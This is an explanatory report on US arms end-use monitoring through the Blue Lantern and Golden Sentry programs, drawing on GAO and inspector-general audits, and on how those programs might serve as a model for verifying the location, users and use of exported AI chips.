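# Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry: arms end-use monitoring as a model for verifying exported AI chips

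## Who checks American weapons and chips after export

The United States is the world's largest provider of weapons and military services to other countries. Its transfers reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Recipients must promise to use the weapons only for agreed purposes, keep them secure, and not pass them on without permission. These promises still apply after delivery. Officials use the term end-use monitoring for checking that an exported item's location, holder and use comply with the export terms. Much of this work concerns diversion, the movement of an item to a place or holder that the terms do not allow.

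The State Department checks exported American weapons through a program called Blue Lantern, and the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) does so through Golden Sentry. Neither program covers the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of those chips too, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, is responsible for them and does its own checks. Using the weapons programs as a model for chips is an analogy, not an established policy, and how far it holds depends on the legal basis of each system.

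### Government sales and commercial sales

A foreign country can obtain American weapons through a government sale or a commercial sale. In a government sale, the US and foreign governments agree on the transfer. The main channel is Foreign Military Sales, where the two governments set the terms in a "letter of offer and acceptance." The Defense Department also equips partner forces under its own programs. In a commercial sale, an American company gets an export license from the State Department and sells directly to the foreign buyer.

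The President has the legal duty to monitor both government and commercial arms exports. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13637* (2013) delegates this duty to the Secretary of State for licensed commercial exports and to the Secretary of Defense for Foreign Military Sales. Monitoring is therefore split between two programs, with Blue Lantern covering the commercial exports and Golden Sentry the government sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*.

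The split also makes practical sense because the US government has different leverage in each case. In a government sale it is the seller, and inspection is one of the terms of sale. *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*, from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages the program, explains that recipients agree to protect an article about as well as the United States would and to let US officials observe and review its use. These duties are in the standard terms of every letter of offer and acceptance, according to a textbook chapter from DSCU, the Defense Department's school for people who work on arms transfers. The inspectors usually belong to the security cooperation organization, the Defense Department office at a US diplomatic post that manages arms transfers. The department therefore has both the right to inspect and staff in the country. According to DSCA's manual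 for these sales, the partner nation becomes responsible for the weapon once ownership passes, but US officials still have a duty to help verify its use and security.

The US government is not a party to the contract in a commercial sale, but it controls the license, so much of the checking concerns the people named in the application. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *defense export checks find compliance improvements* describes Blue Lantern's checks as tests of the bona fides of foreign parties, which officials can run before the license, before shipment or after it. Every export under State's arms regulations is open to such a check, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring*, but this does not mean that every export is checked.

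### What section 40A requires

Both programs rest on section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, the main American law on arms exports. Congress added the section in July 1996, and it is codified in the U.S. Code as *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*. Congress had added a different section 40A to the same act three months earlier, as part of an antiterrorism law. The monitoring section requires the President to establish a program for monitoring weapons and military services after sale, lease or export. "To the extent practicable", he must design the program to give "reasonable assurance" that recipients comply with American requirements on use, transfer and security, and that the articles serve the purposes for which the United States provided them.

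Each of those qualifications weakens the requirement somewhat. "Practicable" allows for wars, refused access and small budgets. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean high confidence short of certainty, but section 40A does not define the phrase. It also sets no number of visits, share of weapons to count or tolerable rate of loss. An agency can therefore lose track of some weapons and still meet the standard.

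The duty does apply to a program's design, though. A program that counted weapons very well would still fall short if it was not designed to test one of the promises. In 2022, GAO found that Golden Sentry's activities were not designed to show whether recipients used weapons for unauthorized purposes. It recommended that the Defense Department evaluate whether the program gives reasonable assurance on that point. By September 2024, the department was working with State on a study.

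Congress also told the President to concentrate on verifying the end use of articles that contain sensitive technology, are particularly vulnerable to diversion or misuse, or could have significant consequences if diverted. To identify risky exports, the section refers to the standards of Blue Lantern, which already existed in 1996. The program must also prevent diversion of the technology inside a weapon, for example by reverse engineering, and this requirement omits the words "reasonable assurance". The President must report to Congress every year on the cost and staffing of the monitoring, and since 2002 the report has had to include the findings on small arms.

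### Three kinds of violation

Under American law, a recipient breaks the terms of an export by using an article for an unauthorized purpose, transferring it to an unauthorized holder, or failing to keep it secure. GAO calls these purpose, transfer and security violations and describes cases of each.

Purpose is the hardest to verify, because agreements do not always define permitted uses precisely. If an agreement doesn't specify purposes, the recipient may use the equipment only for those that the Arms Export Control Act allows, including internal security, legitimate self-defense and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In one case GAO examined, DSCA reported that a partner might be using an American aircraft for unauthorized purposes. State found no violation, because the letter of offer and acceptance had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and told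 the embassy to have the requirements clarified.

Transfer violations can be blatant. In one country, a hostile armed group was driving vehicles that the United States had provided to the government, and the State Department judged two such incidents to be violations. Other violations can be hard to see from outside, because the equipment may never leave the country or even the partner's armed forces. Elsewhere, an American official noticed markings on US-provided vehicles that suggested the partner had moved them to an unauthorized unit.

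Security violations range from trivial ones, such as a storeroom door without the required type of lock, to serious ones. In one serious case, a partner moved American fighter jets to bases that the US government had not approved and flew them from there.

The law reserves its heaviest penalty for "substantial" violations, those that involve large quantities or have grave consequences. If the President or Congress finds one, the recipient can lose its eligibility for further weapons until the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not recur. The State Department judged the two vehicle incidents nonsubstantial.

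### Why accelerators fall to the Commerce Department

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a chip built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Export law treats it as a dual-use good, which *The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2013) defines as an item with both civilian and military applications. The same chips can rank products for an online shop or train a model for military intelligence work. The State Department licenses exports of munitions, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Commerce acts through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under the Export Administration Regulations.

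Section 40A covers only articles and services exported under the Arms Export Control Act or the Foreign Assistance Act. AI accelerators are exported under neither law, so they fall outside Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry. The standard of reasonable assurance does not apply to them either, even if an advanced chip fits the description of sensitive technology that is vulnerable to diversion.

A second difference is that every licensed weapon is open to monitoring, but many accelerators need no license, depending on the destination and the customer. Until November 2026, an exporter needed a license to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and to ship them anywhere if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and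 Security (BIS) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries requiring a license, with an exception for companies from the United States. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new rule, cites a high risk of diversion. For most other buyers, the exporter does not apply for a license, so BIS has no license terms to check the buyer against.

American export rules still apply to a chip once it is abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that a foreign firm that resells one remains liable under those rules. But a chip can pass through several companies on its way to a data center, going from Nvidia to a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, then to a distributor, then to one of many small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does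 unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. They must investigate warning signs, but they have no general duty to go and check where the chips ended up.

Exporting an AI chip legally resembles a commercial arms sale, because the seller is a private company and the government's leverage is the license. Physically checking the chips is more like Golden Sentry's work, since they carry serial numbers and sit in buildings that an inspector could visit. But Golden Sentry gets its access from sale agreements in which the host government (the government of the country where the item is kept) has accepted inspection, and BIS has no such agreements.

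### Location, user and use

When the US government licenses an export, it relies on promises about where the goods will be, who will hold them and how they will be used. Avellar and Grunewald sort the methods for checking chips into the same three categories. Location verification checks whether the chips are still where the license allows, user verification checks whether the companies that buy or access the computing power are legitimate, and use verification checks whether anyone is using that power for a prohibited purpose. Evidence for one kind of verification can be worthless for another.

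Location is the easiest to check. An inspector can read a serial number and compare it with a list. Officials in one security cooperation organization told GAO that a colleague had discovered the loss of some night vision devices this way. Avellar and Grunewald give on-site inspection of data centers their top rating for effectiveness, along with two newer methods: asking the owner to send in a randomly chosen chip at short notice, and timing a chip's signed reply to a trusted server to establish its maximum distance from the server. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not test results, and the researchers acknowledge that a visit can go wrong. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with ties to Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. The accused had allegedly replaced the servers they shipped with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's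 labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who only counted stickers would have found nothing missing.

To establish who uses an exported item, an inspector also needs evidence such as company registers, ownership records, contracts and the markings on a vehicle. The party that holds a weapon is usually the party that uses it. This is less certain with AI chips because of remote access, in which a customer uses a data center's computing power over a network without ever holding the chips. Every chip can be in its authorized rack, under its authorized owner, while a company that could not lawfully have bought it rents its computing power from another continent. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026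 rule departs from that position by requiring a license when a data center supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The control can also apply after the original export, so chips already installed abroad may need a new authorization if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

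Evidence of how exported weapons and chips are used is the scarcest kind. GAO found that American officials learned of 12 potential violations of all kinds from news reports and social media, and an inspector in a storeroom would have little chance of learning what a partner did with an aircraft last month. Inspecting a chip reveals even less, since chips look the same whatever they compute. Yet the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, so whether a data center needs a license can depend on the software a customer runs. Avellar and Grunewald offer two methods for checking use. They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low in effectiveness, and auditing how much computing power cloud providers allot to their customers as medium.

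### What the auditors can and cannot show

Most of what the public knows about how these programs work in practice comes from auditors. GAO works for Congress and can examine all three departments. The Defense Department's inspector general is an independent office inside that department, so it naturally focuses on Golden Sentry.

An audit of this kind examines how the agency does its job rather than the exported weapons themselves. For its 2025 report on violations, GAO compared State's conduct with federal standards for internal control, under which managers should assign responsibility, write down procedures and keep records of their decisions. GAO staff read the files, interviewed officials at 10 diplomatic posts and visited five countries, where they watched inventory checks. This work can establish fairly firmly that an office has no written procedure or cannot produce a record of a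 decision.

GAO's review cannot establish how many weapons have gone astray. GAO examined 12 incidents in detail, chosen for variety, and warns against generalizing from them to the rest. It picked the five countries because each had alleged violations. The review also excluded commercial sales, so its findings do not apply to Blue Lantern. The Defense Department's list of incidents includes only those that someone noticed and reported. In 15 cases, the recipients had reported a loss, a storage problem or a modification, and American officials told GAO that some partners are more willing or able to report than others. A country may therefore have a long list of incidents because it is careless with its weapons or because it reports problems more honestly than its neighbors.

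## Blue Lantern: checking buyers of commercially sold arms

The State Department started Blue Lantern in 1990, six years before Congress wrote section 40A, according to Mark Jensen on the legal site JD Supra. The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses commercial arms exports, runs the program through its policy office. That office relies on embassy staff to do the checks abroad. Of the directorate's other offices, one rules on license applications and another pursues violations.

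Officials can run a check at three points. A pre-license check takes place while the application is pending and tests whether the foreign parties are who they claim to be, whether the details of the deal match the application, and whether the named end user ordered the goods. A pre-shipment check takes place after the department has approved a deal but before the goods ship, if new information casts doubt on the deal. These checks are relatively rare, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2023). A post-shipment check takes place after delivery, to confirm that the parties on the license received the goods and are using them as the license allows.

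### How officials select a license

Most checks begin with a warning sign. Analysts in the directorate look at the buyer, the type of weapon, the country and the shipping arrangements. Jensen's examples of warning signs are unusual routing and destinations with a history of weak export controls. Licensing officers, the State Department's regional offices and other agencies, such as the Defense Department, can also refer a case.

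The directorate also compares the names on each application with a watch list, which had about 295,000 entries in fiscal year 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some of the listed parties are barred from receiving American arms, while others only need a closer look. Staff reviewed 173,514 name matches that year and opened more than 390 checks, about one for every 440 matches, so they must settle nearly all matches at their desks. The list also grew by about 54,000 entries that year, although the directorate reported adding only 3,750, and the law firm's summary doesn't explain the difference.

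The State Department checks very few licenses. In fiscal 2021, it opened checks on 281 of 19,125 authorizations and requests for authorization, or about 1.5 percent. The historical norm is roughly 1 percent, according to GAO. If the directorate handled a similar number of authorizations in fiscal 2025, its 390 or so checks covered about 2 percent.

### What the embassy does

The policy office starts a check by sending a cable to the US embassy in the country concerned. The cable may ask the embassy to confirm the identity of an unfamiliar end user or consignee (the party that receives the shipment, often an intermediary), and may include questions for that party. Embassy officials then write to the host government or the company. The directorate also recommends a visit, particularly if the party is new to it. According to its guidebook for embassies, a visit can reveal things that letters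 and phone calls may not, such as who owns the business and how it secures its stock and keeps its inventory.

Some checks involve little more than a letter. Scoop's *Blue Lantern Level 3* (2007) reproduces an unclassified cable from the US embassy in Lisbon about a post-shipment check on three licenses for night vision devices, which Golden Sentry treats more strictly. The embassy asked the Portuguese armaments directorate to confirm in writing that it had received the devices and was using them as the licenses required. A colonel confirmed receipt. Washington had sent its request in 2006, and the embassy replied on March 20, 2007. A letter may be enough for a NATO ally's defense ministry, but a buyer who had resold the devices could have signed the same one.

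Embassy staff have more to ask about when they check a private dealer, and the check also serves partly as a warning. The directorate's guidance tells staff to inform the dealer that American law requires the checks, that the dealer may not re-export or transfer the goods without permission, and that the department may make further inquiries later.

Since fiscal 2019, the department has also checked foreign defense companies that other foreign companies are buying. Officials review the management and security controls of companies in certain countries of concern, because a new owner might gain access to American technology. GAO reported about 50 of these checks, which the department usually leaves out of its annual totals.

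### Closing the case

The embassy reports its findings by cable, and the directorate then closes the case as favorable or unfavorable. The directorate can also close a case as "no action", for example when logistical problems prevented the embassy from completing the check. It closed four cases this way in fiscal 2021.

After a favorable pre-license check, the policy office recommends that the licensing office issue the license. After an unfavorable one, the directorate can deny the application, attach conditions that reduce the risk, or return the application without action, which is milder than a denial because the exporter may apply again. If the license has already been issued, the directorate can suspend or revoke it. In either case it updates the watch list, so the finding can affect later applications that name the same party, even those from a different exporter.

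The department refers few unfavorable checks to its compliance office. Over fiscal years 2013 to 2021, it ran 4,361 checks, and its policy office referred 85 unfavorable results, according to GAO. If about 30 percent of the checks ended unfavorably, as in fiscal 2021, the policy office referred roughly one unfavorable result in 15. Exporters voluntarily disclosed 8,547 potential violations during the same period, so the department learns of most potential violations from American companies that report themselves, and Blue Lantern adds very few. But counting referrals undervalues the program, because a check that stops a bad deal before shipment may leave no violation to pursue.

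Export Law Blog, which comments on American export rules, raises exporters' complaint that under this procedure someone can end an application by whispering a derogatory remark about the buyer to an investigator. The complaint is hard to test because the department publishes totals but little about individual cases. The blog's *Beware My Power, Blue Lantern's Light!* (2007) recounts that the Federation of American Scientists had to file a records request to get the full list of unfavorable findings for fiscal years 2002 to 2004. Derogatory information is also a common ground for an unfavorable finding. In fiscal 2025, the category that covers both derogatory information and parties the department considers unreliable accounted for 29 cases.

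### The annual figures

The fiscal 2021 figures below come from GAO. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from summaries of the State Department's annual reports by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, including *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

| Fiscal year | Checks opened | Cases closed | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 (30%) |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 (36%) |
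| 2025 | more than 390 | more than 350 | 27% |

Many checks run from one year into the next, so the cases closed in a given year are not the same as those opened in it. In fiscal 2019 the unfavorable share was higher still, at more than 40 percent, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*. Earlier figures are not comparable because the department changed its counting method that year. It had counted every application that a check might indirectly affect, and now counts only those with a direct bearing on the check. The department said the old method could include irrelevant cases and give false assurance of favorable results.

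In fiscal 2025, the most common reason for an unfavorable finding was that the foreign party refused to cooperate, which happened in 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In 20 cases, officials could not confirm that the party had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that it existed. Five cases involved a lack of secure storage. Together with the 29 cases of derogatory information or unreliable parties, these add up to 118. Only about 95 cases were unfavorable (27 percent of roughly 350 closed cases), so some probably had more than one reason.

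The 2025 checks covered 82 countries. Europe accounted for 37 percent of the checks, as did East Asia and the Pacific, while South and Central Asia accounted for only 4 percent. In regions with few checks, the unfavorable share swings widely from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, it rose from 16.7 to 50 percent in South and Central Asia and fell from 40 to 10 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. The department opened only about six checks in South and Central Asia in 2024 and about three in sub-Saharan Africa, so one or two results can account for most of such a change. The fall in Europe, from 41.4 to 22 percent, is based on many more cases and is harder to attribute to chance.

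### Why the unfavorable rate is not the diversion rate

Officials choose most cases because of warning signs, which is the main reason these figures don't show that about a third of commercially exported American weapons go astray.

Suppose the directorate approves 20,000 licenses in a year, and 400 of them, or 2 percent, involve a party that would fail a check. Analysts pick the 300 licenses that look most suspicious, and 90 of these fail, so the unfavorable rate is 30 percent. Applying that rate to all 20,000 licenses would give an estimate of 6,000 bad ones, 15 times the actual number. The other 310 bad licenses would be among the 19,700 that nobody checked.

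The same 90 failures in 300 checks could also come from a much worse situation, in which 2,000 of the licenses were bad and the analysts were less skilled at spotting them. To tell the two situations apart, the department would have to check some licenses at random, because the unfavorable rate would be the same in both. A random sample of 300 would contain about six bad licenses in the first situation and about 30 in the second. But random checks would find fewer problems per visit, and an office that can check only 1 or 2 percent of its licenses has good reason to use its visits on suspicious ones.

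An unfavorable finding also covers much more than diversion. A company may refuse to answer because it is hiding something, or because it resents questions from a foreign embassy. A check may find poor locks at a warehouse where no rifles are missing. In fiscal 2024 the department recorded unauthorized re-export or retransfer as the reason for an unfavorable finding in only four of the 341 cases it closed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That share is not a diversion rate, because the cases include pre-license checks, which concern goods that have not yet left the United States.

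Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of unfavorable checks fell from 36 to 27 percent between 2024 and 2025. Buyers may have become more reliable, but the department also opened about a third more checks. If it was already checking the most suspicious cases, the additional ones would tend to be less suspicious, and the share would fall even if buyers behaved the same. Better intelligence about which buyers to check would raise the share and make the program appear to be failing.

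### Late checks and untrained officers

GAO's account of Blue Lantern doesn't include the cost and staffing figures that section 40A requires the President to report. The best public evidence on staffing comes from the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of State Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Export Licensing* (2019), which included visits to two diplomatic posts in summer 2018.

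At both posts, the officer responsible for Blue Lantern had never done the job before and had received it as an extra duty after arriving, with no earlier training on the program. One of them checked a firearms dealer without giving any of the three explanations that the guidance requires, and told the auditors that she hadn't known about them. The department had no standard training program for these officers and did not track when they left their posts. The auditors recommended a database of all current Blue Lantern officers because the department's records of who was responsible were so poor.

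This delayed the checks themselves. The directorate asks for the results of pre-license checks within 30 days and of post-shipment checks within 45. At one post, the departing officer had not handed over the work, and one check was more than 300 days overdue and another more than 600. Washington had waited almost a year after its request before sending a reminder about the more overdue one. When the auditors visited, the new officer still couldn't complete it, because the colleague who knew the right people in the host government had left. At the other post, seven checks were between 77 and 343 days late. That post had gone without a Blue Lantern officer for at least three months, and the host government typically took two months to answer. The auditors had planned to observe checks in the Philippines too, but canceled the visit because both the embassy's Blue Lantern officer and the substitute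 had unexpectedly left.

The audit also reviewed the files of 21 license applications. Six had required a pre-license check, and embassies carried out all six properly. Three met the 30-day target and a fourth took 33 days, but the other two, both in one country, took 151 and 206 days because its government was slow to respond. The findings show how much a check can depend on one official's contacts, but they can't show how common such delays were across the program, because the auditors deliberately chose high-risk applications and visited only two posts.

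Late checks also hurt honest exporters, who can lose orders to foreign competitors while waiting for a license. The auditors warned that long delays could make American firms less competitive. Officials told GAO that by March 2022 the directorate had implemented all of the audit's recommendations, including those on training and the database. It is unclear whether checks are now faster, because the law firm's summaries for 2024 and 2025 contain no completion times.

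### Before shipment and after it

Blue Lantern works best before goods leave the United States. The State Department doesn't need to prove then that a buyer is dishonest, because it can withhold the license if the buyer won't answer. A check is also much easier than recovering a shipment that has disappeared, and it focuses on the intermediaries who could illegally divert an order that looks legitimate. The Commerce Department uses pre-license checks for the same purpose.

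Such a check might have prevented the case that prompted the 2019 audit. In July 2017, an American manufacturer applied to send 400,000 rifles and 586 million rounds of ammunition to the Philippine customs bureau. The deal was worth more than $1 billion. A licensing officer authorized to approve deals of up to $50 million issued the license in August, without the notice to Congress that the law required. In October the manufacturer asked the US embassy in Manila for help because it could not reach the deal's intermediary. The directorate then learned that the intermediary and a Florida company named in the application had "disappeared", and that a Philippine customs officer involved in the deal had lost his job. It revoked the license in November. Blue Lantern only screens deals that someone selects, and this application was not among the six in the Office of Inspector General's sample that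 had required a check. If an embassy officer had tried to visit the intermediary in July, the officer might have discovered the problem before the department issued the license.

After shipment, the department's position is weaker. It can revoke what remains of a license and refuse future ones, but this matters much less to a dealer who has already resold the goods and closed the business than to one who wants more American goods. A post-shipment check also shows only what was true at the time of the inquiry. If an embassy officer finds 200 rifles in a dealer's storeroom in March, the dealer can still sell them in April. Blue Lantern does not schedule yearly recounts, so the department would need another warning sign or a tip before it opened a second check.

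## Golden Sentry: counting weapons by serial number

Golden Sentry requires yearly recounts only of the weapons that the Defense Department considers most sensitive. The department calls this enhanced monitoring. Everything else that the US government sells or gives to foreign forces gets routine monitoring, in which officials watch for problems while doing other work. The rules for both are in DSCA's *End Use Monitoring (EUM)*, a chapter of the agency's manual for government sales. In each country, the security cooperation organization, which the manual now calls the US Military Group, does the monitoring.

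### Routine monitoring

Routine monitoring covers equipment such as armored vehicles, aircraft, warships and standard ammunition. Staff must make at least one observation every quarter and record it in DSCA's online database. Under the manual, they should use every opportunity to observe equipment, such as a visit to a base for another purpose. When GAO staff accompanied officials to one foreign base, the officials saw American-supplied helicopters being serviced and later filled in a routine monitoring report.

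The official who files the report doesn't need to have seen the equipment. Staff can rely on what other American personnel have seen, the partner's own records, or even television and newspaper coverage, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Transferred to U.S. Southern Command* (2025).

The rules set no minimum number of items for staff to observe. For routine equipment, the database lists the types and quantities a country has received, but not where they are, so staff can't match what they see on a base to a particular entry. If a country bought 20 helicopters and an official sees four of them in a hangar, the official has accounted for those four on that day, but not for the other 16. Routine monitoring can therefore catch a visible problem, such as the vehicle markings that pointed to an unauthorized unit, but it can't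 establish that nothing is missing.

### Which weapons get enhanced monitoring

The Army, Navy or Air Force usually proposes an item for enhanced monitoring. A general, an admiral or a senior civilian must sign the request, and DSCA and the State Department decide on it. Other agencies and Congress can also ask for enhanced monitoring and sometimes make it a condition of approving a sale.

The military departments must consider what would happen if the item reached the wrong hands. An adversary might learn enough from it to erode an American military advantage, or might compromise the encryption that US forces use to communicate. Someone might also attack directly with a weapon that is easy to carry and hide. DSCA's example is man-portable air-defense systems, missiles such as the Stinger that one person can fire at an aircraft.

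DSCA keeps its current list of enhanced items on a restricted website. National Law Review's *Golden Sentry Program Report FY2020 Government to Government End Use Monitoring* lists communications security equipment, night vision devices, portable air-defense systems, drones and several types of missile. The missiles that DoD OIG names include the Tomahawk, the Harpoon and the Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM). Night vision devices are small enough to steal easily, and they let whoever holds them fight in the dark.

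Enhanced monitoring uses American and partner resources, so each military department must review every year whether its items still need it. The list may also shrink for political reasons. The Trump administration's arms transfer strategy directs agencies to address "inefficiencies" in enhanced monitoring, and the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* reads most of these directives as implying less regulation.

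### What the buyer agrees to and who pays

A letter of offer and acceptance for enhanced items contains a special note on security and accountability, which can require the buyer to count the items itself, more often than the Americans do. In Chile, for example, the letter for one type of weapon required the armed forces to inventory the weapons by serial number twice a year. The American inspector then has to check the buyer's counts as well as the weapons. When the United States gives enhanced items away under its own programs, the partner may instead have to sign a separate control plan with similar duties.

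Before delivery, inspectors from the responsible military department also check the buyer's storage site against Defense Department standards. If the site does not meet them, the buyer must correct the problem or adopt a substitute measure that the inspectors accept. DSCA prohibits sending enhanced items to an uncertified site, but it exempts night vision devices, encryption equipment and areas it has declared hostile. A certificate from one military department is valid for another department's weapons in the same risk category.

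The US government pays for the regular inspections out of administrative funds for Foreign Military Sales and Foreign Military Financing, which gives countries aid to buy weapons. The price of the sale includes the cost of certifying storage sites. The buyer also pays for any controls the United States demands beyond the normal inspections, such as frequent testing or keeping the item in American custody, though it may be able to use American aid to do so.

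Each security cooperation organization has to log its spending after an enhanced inspection and forecast its costs for the next two years. DSCA uses these records for the annual report to Congress that section 40A requires. The logs also show how much of the work is travel, since they cover trips to count existing weapons and check future deliveries, as well as training.

### An enhanced inventory, step by step

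Before enhanced items leave for the buyer, the military department sends their serial numbers to DSCA, which enters them in the database. Inspectors then know how many items a country should have and which ones. They must see every item, not just a sample, within 90 days of delivery and again within a year of each previous inventory.

The inspector must be an American citizen employed by the US government, while contractors and local embassy staff may carry out routine checks. Before the visit, the inspector looks up the items due for inspection and the sites listed for them in the database, then arranges access with the partner's armed forces, so the partner knows about the visit in advance.

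In the storeroom, the inspector reads each serial number and compares it with the list. Some weapons contain a component with its own number, which may not be visible from the outside. In that case, the inspector also has to consult the weapon's logbook to confirm that the right component is in the right weapon. The inspector has to compare the logbook with the American record too, because the logbook and the weapon could match each other but differ from that record.

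Missiles are usually stored in containers, and opening hundreds of them every year would be slow. If the partner agrees, American staff can make the inventory by serial number easier by sealing the containers with Golden Sentry cables or labels. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals when he counted missiles, and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. An intact seal suggests that nobody has opened the container since an American closed it. Its value therefore depends on the count made at that time and on keeping spare seals away from anyone who might replace a broken one. DSCA supplies the seals, and only US government personnel may control them.

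The inspector also fills in a security checklist for each storage building, covering items such as fences, doors, locks, lighting, key control and the list of people allowed inside. If the site's certificate relied on a substitute measure, such as extra guards instead of a stronger fence, the inspector must confirm that the measure is still in place.

If an item is absent, often for a good reason, the inspector records whether it is deployed, under repair, fired, destroyed or lost. If the partner has deployed a weapon, staff must count it within 90 days of its return. If it is in the United States for repair, they must confirm this with the military program office or the company doing the work. A loss must be reported immediately to DSCA, the State Department and the regional military command. The partner must then explain in writing what happened and what it is doing to recover the item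 and prevent another loss. DSCA should receive this explanation within 30 days. An American official must witness a partner's disposal of any enhanced item. DSCA has separate rules for counting in war zones.

After the visit, the inspector enters the results in the database, attaches the checklists and formally notifies the partner of any problems. Under the manual, the inspector asks for a report on the corrective action within 60 days.

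### Checking the inspectors

The same office that conducts the inventory also enters it in the database, so a careless inspector could report a perfect count. The regional military command is supposed to review the records every quarter. DSCA also sends its own teams on compliance assessment visits, which it called "Tiger Team Visits" until its *Update of Chapter 8 of the Security Assistance Management Manual (SAMM)* (2007) renamed them.

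DSCA plans these visits two years ahead. When choosing countries, it considers the sensitivity and number of a country's weapons, the country's record, the record of the American office there, and the stability of the region. It may also choose a country because the team can visit a neighbor on the same trip. About 90 days before a visit, DSCA tells the American office which items it wants to inspect, and the office works out which sites to visit. The team reviews the files, inspects the sites and counts weapons. It then rates both the partner and the American office as outstanding, satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. The office has 90 days after receiving the report to explain how it has corrected any problems.

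Compliance visits are a better test of whether a partner still has the weapons than of how well it guards them on an ordinary day, because the partner gets three months' notice. In that time it can repair a fence or update its paperwork, but producing a missing missile with the right serial number would be much harder. Even so, four of the incidents on DSCA's list came from compliance visits, according to GAO. They involved suspected transfers to unauthorized maintenance facilities, poor storage security or possible unauthorized use.

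DSCA can also assess compliance remotely, though according to its manual this is less thorough than a visit. If intelligence or another source points to a particular violation, the agency's director can order a focused assessment outside the normal schedule.

### GAO's 2000 review and what changed

Much of this system dates from after 2000, when GAO found that the Defense Department had not effectively implemented any of the monitoring and reporting requirements that Congress had added to the Arms Export Control Act. The department had not told its staff abroad what routine monitoring involved, so their interpretations varied. The staff also weren't getting the information they needed to apply the department's standards for deciding when a country needed an end-use check. They made no checks in 16 countries between fiscal years 1997 and 1999, even though at least one of the standards applied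 in each.

The department had specific requirements for checking Stingers, but it relied on the host countries' records to account for them, and some countries kept better records than others. When the department inventoried the missiles worldwide, it found discrepancies that left some unaccounted for. Those missiles could have been stolen or fired in training without being recorded, and there was no way to tell which from the records.

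The department also relied on host countries' records for AMRAAMs. The sales agreements gave American personnel the right to check these missiles, but GAO found through its survey and field visits that they had never done so. The department could not tell Congress what its monitoring cost because it did not require staff to track the time and money they spent on it.

DSCA assigned Golden Sentry duties across the department in 2002 and described the approach to enhanced items as "trust with verification". In 2004, it set out the requirements for each type of monitoring visit in its manual, and the department began reporting the program's activities and costs to Congress. It also started developing checklists for the enhanced items. By 2010, DSCA's *Security Assistance Management Manual (SAMM), E-Change 166* required an enhanced monitoring note in every sale of AMRAAMs or their guidance sections.

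The department did not manage to reconcile the Stinger inventories, and GAO marked this recommendation as not implemented. GAO had found in 2004 that the department's own records of how many missiles it had sold, and to whom, were incomplete and unreliable. An inspector who checks a storeroom against a list can't discover that a missile is missing if it was never on the list, so it matters that the military departments now supply serial numbers before delivery.

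### The 2025 audit of five South American countries

In March 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general published an audit of how well Golden Sentry worked in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay. None of the five was at war with another country, although armed conflict continued in parts of Colombia, so the audit shows how the system performs under fairly ordinary conditions.

The auditors examined the database records for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 to cover the time before and after the height of the pandemic. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they also visited 11 military sites in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, inspecting 14 storage facilities and reviewing 629 enhanced items. Paraguay and Uruguay had few weapons to inspect, so the auditors reviewed only their records. They chose the countries partly for the value of their American weapons and their scores on a corruption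 index, and favored sites with many enhanced items. The results don't necessarily apply to the rest of the region.

| Country | Enhanced inventories on time | Security checklists missing | Quarters with a recorded routine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 48% | 6 of 21 | 20 of 20 |
| Chile | 30% | 8 of 19 | 9 of 20 |
| Colombia | 90% | 5 of 15 | 18 of 20 |
| Paraguay | 76% | 0 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
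| Uruguay | 56% | 4 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| All five | 60% | 23 of 75 | 78 of 100 |

The security cooperation organizations conducted 40 percent of the yearly inventories late. Many were only a few weeks late, but 12 percent came more than 500 days after the previous inventory, and in Chile 34 percent did. Security inspections were even less regular. The auditors found that the average time between inspections exceeded a year in 14 of the 15 sets of records for which they calculated it. At one Chilean facility it was 930 days. Some inspections may have taken place without leaving a checklist in the database, but the organizations could offer no evidence of them.

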